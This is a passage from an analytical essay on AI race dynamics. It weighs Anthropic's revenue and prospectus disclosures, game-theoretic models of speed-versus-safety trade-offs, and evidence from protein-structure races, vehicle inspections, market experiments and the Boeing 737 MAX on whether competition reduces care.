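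Commercial positions change more slowly than test scores, but they have changed too. OpenAI's early start was valuable, but it did not shut competitors out of the market. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. In September 2025, when Anthropic was projecting annualised revenue of $9 billion by the end of the year, Weber and Renbarger cited outside estimates of $15 billion to $20 billion for OpenAI. On these forecasts, the ratio of OpenAI's revenue to Anthropic's would fall from over five to about two in a single year.

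Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned revenue of $4.7 billion between January and March 2026 and more than twice as much, $11.6 billion, over the next three months. Growth then slowed to just under 50% in the third quarter.

Mowshowitz links the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's. If he is right, losing the lead hurt Anthropic quickly, mostly by slowing its growth, though revenue still rose by more than $5 billion in the quarter. This suggests that a leader has an advantage in winning new work even when existing customers are reluctant to leave. But Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products may be nearing saturation, in which case the slowdown would be weak evidence about the value of being first.

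### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the company's own account of its business for prospective investors. An amendment on 2 November added the third-quarter results, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Such a filing needs careful reading because a company that can be sued for misleading investors has reason to be truthful, but also to list every danger its lawyers can think of.

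More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News. This shows that customers quickly leave older models when something better is available, so a company cannot rely for long on one successful model. But Anthropic would not necessarily have lost that 80% without the new models. If a customer who spends $1,000 a month on an old model switches to a new one and still spends $1,000, all of that revenue now comes from the new model, but the release has earned nothing extra.

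In an earlier draft of its prospectus, Anthropic linked new models to higher usage and revenue, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which draws on Reuters' reporting. Anthropic concluded in that draft that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. In the revised prospectus, it also tells investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models. On this account, each release brings a temporary advantage, and work on the next model is under way before the last one has finished earning money.

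Anthropic's plans for AI-driven research suggest that being first could be worth more. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the same use of AI may advance its models' capabilities faster than the matching safety work.

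Anthropic also warns that the differences between advanced models may narrow. Being first will be worth little if models become nearly interchangeable, but it could be worth almost everything if AI-driven research gives the leader a growing advantage. Anthropic does not claim to know which will happen, so its investors have to allow for both.

### Why belief in a large prize is enough

Companies have to decide how fast to move before anyone knows how large the prize is, so their decisions depend on what they believe about it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that the first developer of AGI will gain a permanent lead worth $10 trillion, and that skipping a month of tests would raise its own chance of being first by 5 percentage points. Skipping the tests is then worth $5 billion to it on average, before it counts any risk of disaster. In the earlier example, a month with the best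 model brings in only about $1.1 billion. The possibility of a permanent lead can therefore be the stronger reason to hurry, even for a company that is 99% sure the first developer won't gain one.

A company's belief that the first to build AGI will gain a permanent advantage also affects rivals that do not share it. If the company shortens its tests and releases early, sceptical rivals lose customers and perhaps engineers. Investors who hope for that permanent advantage may also give the company more money for chips. The rivals may then have to speed up to protect their ordinary sales.

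Graylin accepts that the race is real but argues that the companies are chasing an illusion. He compares them with Cisco, which made networking equipment for the early internet. Its shares lost more than 86% of their value after March 2000 and did not return to their peak until December 2025, even though its revenue kept growing and it had been right about the internet. Cisco is a good warning against overpaying for a successful company, but it is weaker evidence about being first, because investors could have overpaid whether or not Cisco was first in its market.

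Graylin's argument about who receives the gains is more relevant. He co-wrote a study of 51 successful uses of AI in businesses, which attributed the differences in results to the customer's organisation rather than the choice of model. If a hospital saves money because its managers redesigned the admissions process, it can keep most of the saving, particularly if several suppliers offer suitable models. But this finding concerns tools that people still have to fit into their organisations. If an AGI could redesign the admissions process itself, its developer might keep more of the gain.

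The first company to build AGI might gain a permanent advantage. This is unproven, but the possibility is enough to make companies race. They would stop hurrying for this reason only if they were convinced that the chance was negligible, and evidence that leads were short before AGI cannot establish that.

### Whether short leads reduce the hurry

Short leads lower the stakes of any one release. A company that misses a seven-week lead can win the next one, so it has less reason to risk everything on a single launch than it would if the prize were permanent. Anthropic also grew in the third quarter despite a difficult period, which is mildly reassuring. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training one powerful model because of security concerns. A company would be unlikely to do that if losing even a week would ruin it.

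But delay is expensive even when leads are short. With sales a fifth higher than usual, each week at the top brings in about $260 million. If a rival's next release will end the lead on a set date, each extra week of testing costs the company that sum, whether the lead would have lasted seven weeks or a year. A four-week test would use up more than half of a seven-week lead. Anthropic acknowledges this kind of cost in its prospectus, where it warns that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that do not adopt similar ones.

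A company can sometimes gain by waiting, because it can learn from a rival's mistakes and offer customers a more reliable model. But if the rival's model has a dangerous ability that nobody notices for a year, the rival will have made its extra sales from releasing first long before anyone learns that it was careless.

The pressure also returns with every release, about once every seven weeks by Epoch AI's count. A company that expects only temporary leads can weigh a month of testing against a month of extra sales, while one that believes in a permanent lead must also consider how the money, chips and research tools it gains from one release help it compete for the next. Nobody can tell in advance which release rivals will be unable to match, so a company that believes in a permanent lead has a reason to hurry every time.

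## Models of the trade-off between speed and safety

A large prize for arriving first gives a company a reason to hurry, but a disaster would hurt the company along with everyone else. Anyone who accepts premise 3, that companies sacrifice care for speed, has to explain why fear of disaster does not stop them. Game theory offers an explanation, because companies can each make the best choice available to them and still produce a result they all dislike.

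### A game with two companies

Suppose that two companies compete for a prize of 100, and that each can be careful or fast. Two careful companies have an even chance of winning, and so do two fast ones, but a fast company beats a careful one 80% of the time. Speed also creates a risk of disaster, which would leave both companies with nothing. The risk is zero if both are careful, 10% if one is fast and 20% if both are fast. A company's average payoff is then:

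| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 50 | 18 |
| Company is fast | 72 | 40 |

For example, a lone fast company avoids disaster 90% of the time and then wins 80% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72. Its careful rival's expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18.

Going fast raises a company's payoff from 50 to 72 if its rival is careful, and from 18 to 40 if its rival is fast. Both companies therefore go fast, and each gets 40 instead of the 50 it would get if both were careful. This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company has misjudged the danger, and both would welcome an agreement to be careful if each could trust the other to keep it.

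The result depends on the risk of disaster and on how often a fast company beats a careful one. If the fast company wins only 55% of the time, it gets 49.5, slightly less than the 50 it would get by being careful. A careful company facing a fast one gets 40.5, slightly more than the 40 it would get by speeding up. Both companies then choose care. With a 10% risk of disaster, a company gains from speeding up only if doing so lets it beat a careful rival more than about 56% of the time.

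Greater danger can also lead companies to choose care. If one fast company creates a 40% risk and two create an 80% risk, a lone fast company gets 48 and two fast companies get 10 each, so care is again the better choice whatever the rival does. But a smaller increase in danger only makes the race more harmful. With risks of 30% and 60%, a lone fast company still gets 56, so both companies go fast and get 20 each.

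A disaster might also destroy a business that a company already owns. If both companies own one, and the risks are the original ones, both choose care when each business is worth more than 220, over twice the prize. If only one company owns such a business, it stays careful while its start-up rival goes fast and usually wins.

So far the game leaves out everyone else. If a disaster's harm to outsiders is 1,000, two fast companies impose an expected harm of 200 on them, ten times what the companies lose by racing. Neither company counts this harm, so it doesn't affect their choices. Outsiders could suffer even if the companies were content to race. For example, if speed increased the prize to 130, two fast companies would get 52 each, more than if both were careful, and they would have no reason to want an agreement.

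Speed may also benefit outsiders. If fast development gave customers an extra benefit of 300 whenever there was no disaster, their expected gain of 240 would exceed the combined loss of 220 to the companies and outsiders in the original game. A prisoner's dilemma between companies shows that racing is bad for the companies, but whether it is bad for humanity depends on the size of the benefits and harms to other people.

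### When a larger disaster does not deter anyone

In the original game, a second fast company doubles the risk. Suppose instead that one fast company creates the full 20% risk and a second adds nothing. Suppose also that each company would lose 100 in a disaster, on top of losing the prize.

If a company's rival is careful, the company gets 50 from being careful and 44 from going fast, so it stays careful. If the rival goes fast, the company gets −4 from being careful and 20 from going fast, so it goes fast too. When the rival goes fast, the company faces the same 20% risk of disaster whatever it does. A disaster loss of 10,000 would therefore lower both payoffs equally, and going fast would still be better by 24.

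*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two competitors deciding when to deploy AGI. It identifies a "suicide region" in which they deploy even though the expected payoff, including the risk, is negative. A more severe disaster gives neither competitor a reason to wait, which the paper calls the cancellation effect. It does lower the value of deploying, so the region grows. The same reasoning implies that smaller accidents would not stop the race, since the prize for winning would remain. In practice, though, an accident could change what companies believe about the risk or lead a government to intervene.

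The result depends on the assumptions that the rival will deploy anyway and that coming second is worth almost nothing. According to the same paper, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled the situation before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the first-mover advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk also rules out endless racing.

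The modified game is consistent with both results, because two careful companies have no reason to change and neither do two fast ones. Fear of disaster can therefore help prevent a race but not stop one that is under way. But if a second fast company adds any danger, fear still gives each company some reason to slow down. Two AGI systems would probably not fail in exactly the same circumstances, so slowing down would usually remove some of the risk.

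### Who wins, and how many compete

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams that can each give up some safety to go faster. Once one team succeeds, the others stop, and whether a disaster follows depends only on how careful the winner was. A team gets the most if it wins safely, less if another team wins safely, and nothing after a disaster.

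A team's behaviour depends on how much it values a rival's success. Suppose a team that goes fast beats a careful rival 80% of the time, but a fast winner causes disaster 10% of the time. The team values its own safe success at 100. If it places no value on a rival's safe success, going fast against a careful rival raises its payoff from 50 to 72. If it values a rival's safe success at 80, being careful gives it 90 and going fast gives it 88, so a team that wanted humanity to benefit might hold back. But if the rival were already going fast, the same team would get 81 from going fast and 78 from being careful, so wanting humanity to benefit would not be enough to end the race.

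Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, notes that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman focused mainly on how a team's care depends on what it knows about its own strength and position. A team that knows a rival is level with it has more reason to skip tests than one that knows it is far ahead and can test more without being overtaken.

In Polborn's own model, every company has a competing product, and the least careful company determines the danger to everyone. Taking more risk makes a company's technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point it causes a catastrophe. Polborn compares this with the development of the atomic bomb, which some physicists feared might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would not have gone ahead if the chance of this had been more than about three in a million. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy",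 because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right theory.

If there is no catastrophe, a company's chance of winning the prize is

(its own risk)^α ÷ (the sum of every company's risk^α)

where α measures how decisive a stronger technology is. A company that takes twice as much risk as its only rival wins 67% of the time if α is 1, and 89% of the time if α is 3.

In this model, every company ends up taking the same risk. A company that took less risk than the most reckless one would reduce its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. The shared level of risk depends only on the company that is willing to risk most for the prize, so three cautious companies cannot lower it if a fourth is reckless. If α is high enough, all of them take the greatest risk available, even if each values the prize far less than its survival.

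Polborn finds that two is the most dangerous number of competitors when companies value the prize little compared with survival. If α is 1 and all companies start level, taking 1% more risk raises a company's chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points against one rival, but by only about 0.09 points against nine. A catastrophe would be just as bad for the company in either case, so it has less reason to take the extra risk when it has more rivals.

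A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion about additional companies. In their model, each company divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI leads to disaster. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts more of the pool to speed and raises the risk of disaster. This is plausibly because a company's safety work matters only if that company wins, and a company with nine equal rivals wins only a tenth of the time.

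The two papers differ because they make different assumptions about a new competitor. In Polborn's earlier model, a new competitor adds no danger unless it is more reckless than the others. In the later model, it takes a share of a fixed pool of resources and spends more of that share on speed. Real competitors fit neither description exactly, since they can bring new money and chips into the industry as well as new ways to fail. Whether a third or fourth frontier company makes the race more dangerous therefore cannot be determined from these models.

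Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also identify a critical market size above which companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose safe AGI would bring its developer 100, every company would lose 100 in a disaster, and the risk of disaster is 60%. The winner then gets −20 on average, and a company that loses the race gets −60. Each company would prefer that nobody build AGI, but would rather build it first than have a competitor do so.

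According to Dziuda, companies race because others are racing and a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they raced (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026). The University of Chicago's school of public policy suggests that this helps explain why some AI company leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it. Another possible explanation is that they think the risk is small enough to accept, or that their own company would handle it better than its rivals.

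Below the critical size, companies expect AGI to be worth having, so they have more reason to protect what they would win. Giving each company more resources can then reduce the risk as well as bring AGI sooner. Above the critical size, extra resources still bring AGI sooner but increase the risk.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival

A company's ability to learn from its rival's experience also complicates the choice of when to release a system. In the two-company model of Choi and colleagues, each company can release its system immediately or spend the first of two periods testing it. If one releases a safe system first, it keeps more than half of the market when the other arrives.

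Take again the market from section 2, in which a safe system earns $10 million a year and an unsafe one brings a liability of $200 million. Two companies now share the profit if both are selling, and the liability if both release an unsafe system. Suppose that a year of testing catches every unsafe system, that the two systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, and that the risk is 6%. If both companies test first, each expects to earn $4.7 million. If both release immediately, each expects $3.4 million. What they do depends on how much of the market the first company would keep:

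| Share the first company keeps | Payoff from releasing alone | Payoff from waiting while the rival releases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $4.9 million | $1.9 million | Both release immediately |
| 70% | $4.0 million | $2.8 million | Both release or both wait |
| 60% | $3.0 million | $3.8 million | Both wait |

With a share of 80%, this is another prisoner's dilemma. With 70%, a company releases early only if it expects its rival to do so, a situation that Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out. With 60%, the first-mover advantage is too small to justify the risk.

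A liability of $200 million makes a monopolist choose correctly in this market, but it does not prevent a race between two companies. If both companies release early, the expected gain to society falls from $47 million to $34 million, assuming the same harm and customer benefits as in the earlier example.

Such a race is more likely when companies' systems are similar. If one company's system is safe, its rival's probably is too, so the company can expect strong competition later and has more to gain from winning customers first. This applies to AI companies because they use similar methods and often train their systems on the same data.

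Competition can also lead companies to wait too long. In a version of the example where the risk is 8%, the tests catch only 70% of unsafe systems, and the first company keeps 60% of the market, each company expects to earn $0.5 million if both wait and $1.2 million if both release immediately. If only one releases immediately, it expects to lose $1.3 million, while its rival watches what happens and expects to earn $3.7 million.

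The companies would earn $2.4 million between them if either or both released early, but only $1.0 million if both waited. Both still wait, because each wants the other to discover whether the technology is safe. The delay also reduces society's expected gain in this example, from $12 million to $5.2 million.

For a given first-mover advantage, Choi and colleagues find that companies tend to release too early when the risk is fairly low, wait too long when it is higher, and rightly wait when it is higher still. If the possible harm is large enough, society does best when both companies wait, unless the second period matters sufficiently more than the first. Waiting for a rival to experiment is therefore a real drawback of competition for ordinary products, but it is a weak argument for releasing a system that nobody could withdraw in time.

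### How much faster companies race

Gan estimates how much competition could shorten a particularly dangerous period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, three companies each use half of their computing power to make models stronger and 5% for safety research. The period lasts 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If all three followed a rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%.

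These are scenario values, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies would use half of their computing power for research. Gan then calculated how strongly the market would have to reward a head start to make this their best choice. A one-year lead would have to multiply a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Because Gan assumed that companies would race this hard, the model can show what would have to be true for them to do so, but not whether they would.

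The difference between 18 and 69 months comes from how much extra safety a company demands before it accepts a month's delay. A month costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff because later profits are worth less, and another 2.5% because it becomes less likely to win the prize. The company also counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, since a catastrophe would destroy its rivals' businesses as well as its own. It therefore compares these costs with only a third of the reduction in hazard, and its threshold is three times as high:

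3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25% a month

Gan measures this threshold in accumulated hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small. Under a common rule, all the companies slow down together, so none loses ground. The rule also reflects the danger to all of them. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it reduces hazard by just 0.25%, so the companies would accept far more delay than they would without the rule.

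Catastrophe is more likely in the race than under the common rule because companies compete for the prize and because each counts only part of the danger it creates. Gan estimated the importance of these two factors by removing them one at a time. Removing the contest first would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each company first had to count all the danger it creates, the probability would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then close the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

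The order matters because each force strengthens the other. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight, relative to the danger, to every private gain from speed, including a better chance of the prize. Quoting the 91% alone as the share of the danger that comes from the contest would therefore be misleading.

The results change considerably with the inputs. Gan calculated the following figures, except for the 48 months, which follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

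| Scenario | Racing: duration and probability of catastrophe | Common rule: duration and probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 18 months, 75% | 69 months, 6% |
| Full-speed risk of 25% | 18 months, 25% | 48 months, 4% |
| Full-speed period of 36 months | 36 months, 75% | 84 months, 4% |
| Head start half as valuable | 29 months, 49% | 69 months, 6% |
| Head start twice as valuable | 15 months, 81% | 69 months, 6% |
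| Two companies | 28 months, 53% | 69 months, 6% |
| Four or five companies | 15 months, 81% | 69 months, 6% |

The common rule is safer in every row. It lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points in the main scenario, but by only 21 points when the full-speed risk is 25%. In the 25% case, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average, slightly less than the shared hazard.

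Gan's explanation for the assumed speed fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12%. Companies would use more than half their computing power for research even without a contest, because each would want earlier profits and count only a third of a fairly small danger. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe were 5–10%, but argues that the model should use a higher risk than general estimates because it assumes full-speed development.

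The common rule is also extreme. It leaves only 0.06% of computing power for making models stronger, and it depends on total computing power continuing to double every six months, which would multiply the total about 2,900-fold over 69 months. Companies that could barely improve their models might buy chips more slowly than that, which would make the delay even longer. With a rule that could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 47%, well below 75% but far above 6%.

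### What would break the models

Slower development helps only if people use the extra time to learn how to make AI safer. In Gan's model, each month of safety research makes every later system less dangerous, but each month spent with a dangerous system also adds risk. If safety researchers learned nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and neither racing companies nor a common rule would slow development.

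Gan also leaves out what companies earn from their customers during the dangerous period. In the model, a racing company loses nothing when it moves chips from customers to research, but a real company would lose sales, and some customers might move to a rival. These losses would make the race slower than the model implies and weaken one of Gan's more discouraging results. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25%, racing companies increase their research share from 50% to 75% and leave nothing for customers, so the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Companies that depended on their customers' payments could not do this for long.

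Another weakness is that companies may disagree about the danger. In the original game, greater danger made companies careful again when one fast company created a 40% risk and two created an 80% risk. But companies that wrongly believed the risks were 10% and 20% would still go fast. Competition would tempt them to race, but they would do it only because they underestimated the danger. Better evidence could then make them careful without any change in the prize.

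The models also exaggerate the pressure to race if arriving first is worth less than they assume. The race disappears in the original game when the faster company wins only 55% of the time, and in the example based on Choi and colleagues when the first company keeps only 60% of the market. Short leads like those in section 3 may be worth too little for a company to take a serious risk, unless it hopes for a permanent lead.

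The biggest omission in these models is that safety work can also improve the product. Choi and colleagues leave out companies' own investment in safety, and Gan holds each company's safety share fixed. But training an AI model not to delete a customer's files makes it safer and easier to sell, so a company can gain customers by being careful.

If customers in the original game pay 50% more for a careful company's system, the prize is 150 when a careful company wins. Two careful companies then get 75 each, and a company that switches to going fast gets 72, so neither has a reason to start a race. But a careful company facing a fast one gets only 27, compared with 40 if it speeds up too. A quality premium can therefore be large enough to keep companies careful but too small to end a race that has already begun. For care to be the better choice even against a fast rival, customers would have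 to pay over 122% more.

More productive safety research can also lead companies to take more risks. In Gan's model, when each month of safety research yields more knowledge, racing companies speed up, which offsets 26–34% of the safety gain in most of the cases tested. They are still safer than before.

Customers will pay extra only for safety they can see, such as fewer mistakes in a bank's accounts, so a quality premium does little to prevent the rare catastrophes discussed in section 1.

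## Competition and care in other industries and in experiments

The models of the race predict that companies take less care when they compete to be first. AI companies rarely disclose which tests they skip, so the best measurements of this effect come from other fields. These measurements are most convincing when someone records the quality of the work and the amount of competition varies for reasons unrelated to quality.

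### Races to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first lab to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Labs deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Its dates also show when two labs were working on the same protein. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used about 20,000 structures, each the first for its protein, to find out whether competition made the work worse.

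They used each protein's characteristics to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure, then compared promising proteins (the 90th percentile of the predictions) with unpromising ones (the 10th). Promising proteins were about 60% more likely to attract a race between labs. Labs finished the structures of promising proteins more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

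Promising proteins might simply be harder to work on. To allow for this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams tasked with covering a wide variety of proteins. These teams publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they have less reason to fear a rival. The quality of their structures also fell as proteins became more promising, but much less steeply. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which on this estimate lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. If quality follows a bell curve, that would move a structure from the middle of the ranking to about the 34th percentile.

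Hill and Stein estimate that the publicly funded teams spent nearly two months longer on promising proteins than on unpromising ones, while the competing labs spent about two and a half months less. Competition therefore reduced care most on the promising proteins, where the results mattered most. By a common rule of thumb, about 35% of the competing labs' structures were too coarse for designing drugs.

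The reward for winning was modest. Hill and Stein (2025) estimate in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that the losing team receives 21% fewer citations, and they note in a 2023 draft that these contests are not winner-take-all. Citations are not revenue, but the gap is close to the 20% rise in sales that section 3 assumed for the company with the best AI model. Competition can evidently lower quality without any prospect of a permanent lead, so premise 3 can hold without the most extreme version of premise 2.

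Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They told some that a rival team was almost certainly working on it, and others that a rival was unlikely. Those told to expect a rival planned to finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. The first group also planned fewer checks, but their score on an index of six kinds of check was only 3.4% lower. The drop was between 5% and 10% for repeating key experiments and running extra ones. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers in several sciences gave similar results.

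Hill and Stein asked scientists what they would do, and most of those contacted did not reply. But planned time fell by a third and planned checks by much less, so some of the time saved probably came from working harder or dropping other tasks. Similarly, an AI company that halves the time before a launch has not necessarily halved its testing.

Hill and Stein estimate that other labs later recovered about 75% of the quality lost to racing by producing improved versions of the structures. But a lab usually had to repeat the whole experiment to improve a structure, at about $120,000 each time, and their main estimate of the total cost since 1971 is between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. AI companies can repair many faults more cheaply by updating a model after its release. But an AI model could also do irreversible harm before anyone could correct the mistake, a problem the biologists never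 faced.

### Inspectors who compete for drivers

The labs skimped on care because it took time. Vehicle inspectors skimp on it because their customers do not want them to be careful. Someone who takes an old car for an emissions test wants it to pass, and other people breathe most of the fumes.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State, where the government fixes the price of a test. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate, which averaged 93%, by 0.07 percentage points, or about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise fail.

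The effect was tiny, but its pattern suggests that stations were trying to keep customers. Stations that tested only vehicles from dedicated fleets, and so had no customers to lose, did not respond to nearby rivals. New stations, which had to win customers from established ones, responded several times as strongly as the others. The effect was also concentrated among older cars, whose tests were easier to manipulate.

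*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market, so firms don't choose whether they face a new competitor. The study used 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to compare the same cars and firms before and after a competitor arrived. A new competitor raised a car's chance of passing at an existing station by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test rose from about 90% to 95%, so stations rejected half as many polluting cars. Measured air pollution in those markets rose by about 20%. Stations became lenient even though the government could take away their right to operate.

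Most of the change came with the first competitor, and later ones added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most stations already had rivals. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, a market with several competitors, they found almost no effect there either.

If AI development works the same way, gaining a fifth frontier company or losing one of four might have little effect on how careful the companies are. Observers could then wrongly conclude that competition has no effect on care, because they would never see a frontier company without rivals. But the pattern may not carry over to AI, because drivers choose between almost identical inspections at a fixed price, while AI companies compete on many things besides leniency.

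The inspection studies apply most closely to auditors of AI companies. If the companies could choose and pay the outsiders who check their models, a strict auditor would lose clients to a lenient one. The studies are weaker evidence about how carefully the companies themselves train their models.

A lack of competition does not guarantee care either. Many diesel cars carry a tank of fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, and a bigger tank leaves less room for luggage. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen agreed to limit the size of the tanks, so their cars used less fluid and polluted more. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for colluding, while Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The companies' cooperation harmed people who had not bought their cars, and AI companies that agreed on common safety standards could also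 harm people who don't use their products.

### Experiments with buyers and sellers

In a laboratory, researchers can vary competition while holding everything else constant. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up markets in which participants acted as firms and consumers. A firm could make its product cheaply and harm a third participant, or pay more to avoid the harm. In Switzerland, many firms and consumers persistently chose the harmless product, and consumers paid extra for it. This behaviour mostly continued when the researchers added competing sellers. Harmful production was more common among participants in China. In both countries, consumers in the market showed less concern for others than people did when they made a similar choice on their own.

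FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, from 2019. That replication also found that people cared almost as much about harm spread over many victims as about harm to a few. This is mildly encouraging for AI, which could affect millions of people slightly. However, buyers in these experiments knew that a cheap product would hurt someone. A subscriber to an AI assistant cannot tell whether the developer skipped a month of tests, and the developer may not know what those tests would have found.

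Earlier experiments on competition and morality had produced conflicting results, perhaps because each team designed its own test. In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues therefore invited many teams to design tests of the same question, and ran 45 of the designs with about 18,000 online participants. Competition made people behave slightly worse overall, but the results varied so much between designs that any single experiment, including the Swiss one, is weak evidence about competition in general. The participants also played for small sums and had no investors or career to protect, so we can learn little from these experiments about how large the effect would be inside a trillion-dollar company.

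### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is probably the best-known case in which investigators blamed competition for a deadly lapse in care. In December 2010 its rival Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of the A320 with more efficient engines. The following July American Airlines, long a Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus planes. Boeing then decided to put new engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft.

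The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two of that kind. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

Official investigators differed in how much they said about Airbus. Indonesia's transport safety committee listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, and competition was not among them. The factors included the reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, missing guidance for crews and a badly calibrated replacement sensor. But accident investigators concentrate on the aircraft, its maintenance and its crew, and usually leave a manufacturer's commercial motives to others.

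The majority staff of the US House of Representatives' transport committee did examine those motives in a report of September 2020, which named production pressure as the first of five themes and attributed it to competition with the A320neo. Boeing had, for example, promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the regulator required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator, which gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a minor change. The other four themes were faulty design assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did checks on the regulator's behalf, and Boeing's influence over the regulator.

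Competition with Airbus explains Boeing's hurry and its promise to Southwest. It explains less fully why Boeing concealed information or why the regulator missed the danger, because a monopolist can also hide a fault to save money. Airbus faced the same rivalry, and its A320neo had no comparable disaster. The case makes it plausible that a race can contribute to a catastrophe even in a closely regulated industry, but it cannot show how often this happens.

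### When competition leaves care intact

Airlines compete fiercely too, and flying became safer while they did. The US government controlled fares and routes until 1978. Accident rates continued to fall after it stopped, as the economist Nancy Rose pointed out in a 1992 review of the evidence, although critics had feared that airlines would cut maintenance to offer cheaper tickets. In an earlier study of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986, she had found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, particularly the smaller ones. Financial pressure may therefore have reduced safety at some airlines even though the industry as a whole became safer.

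The government had deregulated fares and routes, but it still set safety rules and inspected planes. An airline could not legally skip a compulsory check, and it knew its rivals were under the same rules. The record after 1978 is therefore good evidence that airlines can compete on price and stay safe under common safety rules, but it is poor evidence that they would do so without them.

Airlines also have their own strong reasons to be careful. The public hears about a crash within hours, investigators usually establish which company was at fault, and that company loses passengers and pays compensation. A company is likely to stay careful under competition when its failures are visible, people can soon trace them to the company, and the company bears the financial cost.

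The Chilean study allows an unusually direct comparison because the same inspections covered both emissions and safety. Stations became more lenient about both when they faced a new competitor. Pollution rose, but Barahona and colleagues found no evidence of more road accidents. They suggest that drivers with bad brakes notice the problem and get them repaired, or drive more carefully in the meantime. Drivers with dirty exhaust don't notice it and lose little from it.

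Applied to the cases in this section and to two possible AI failures, the conditions look like this:

| Failure | Visible soon? | Easy to trace? | Does the seller pay? | Care under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor protein structure | Yes, from its scores | Yes | Very little | Lower |
| Dirty exhaust that passes a test | No | Rarely | Rarely | Lower |
| Airliner crash | Yes | Usually | Yes, heavily | Improved overall, with serious exceptions |
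| AI assistant that deletes a customer's files | Yes | Usually | Yes, in lost business | Probably high |
| Dangerous ability that no test has revealed | Perhaps not for years | Perhaps not | Only up to what it owns | Probably too low |

Anyone could look up a protein structure's quality scores, but the lab that published first still got most of the credit. Similarly, a public ranking of AI companies by safety would change little if customers and investors ignored it.

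Boeing's case shows that even all three conditions together can fail. The company lost more than $20 billion because of the MAX, and regulators in many countries grounded the plane for over a year and a half. Its managers could have predicted that a fatal design fault would be ruinous, but they either did not believe the danger was real or did not learn of it in time. An AI company's managers could make the same mistake about a far less familiar technology.

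### Customers and bystanders

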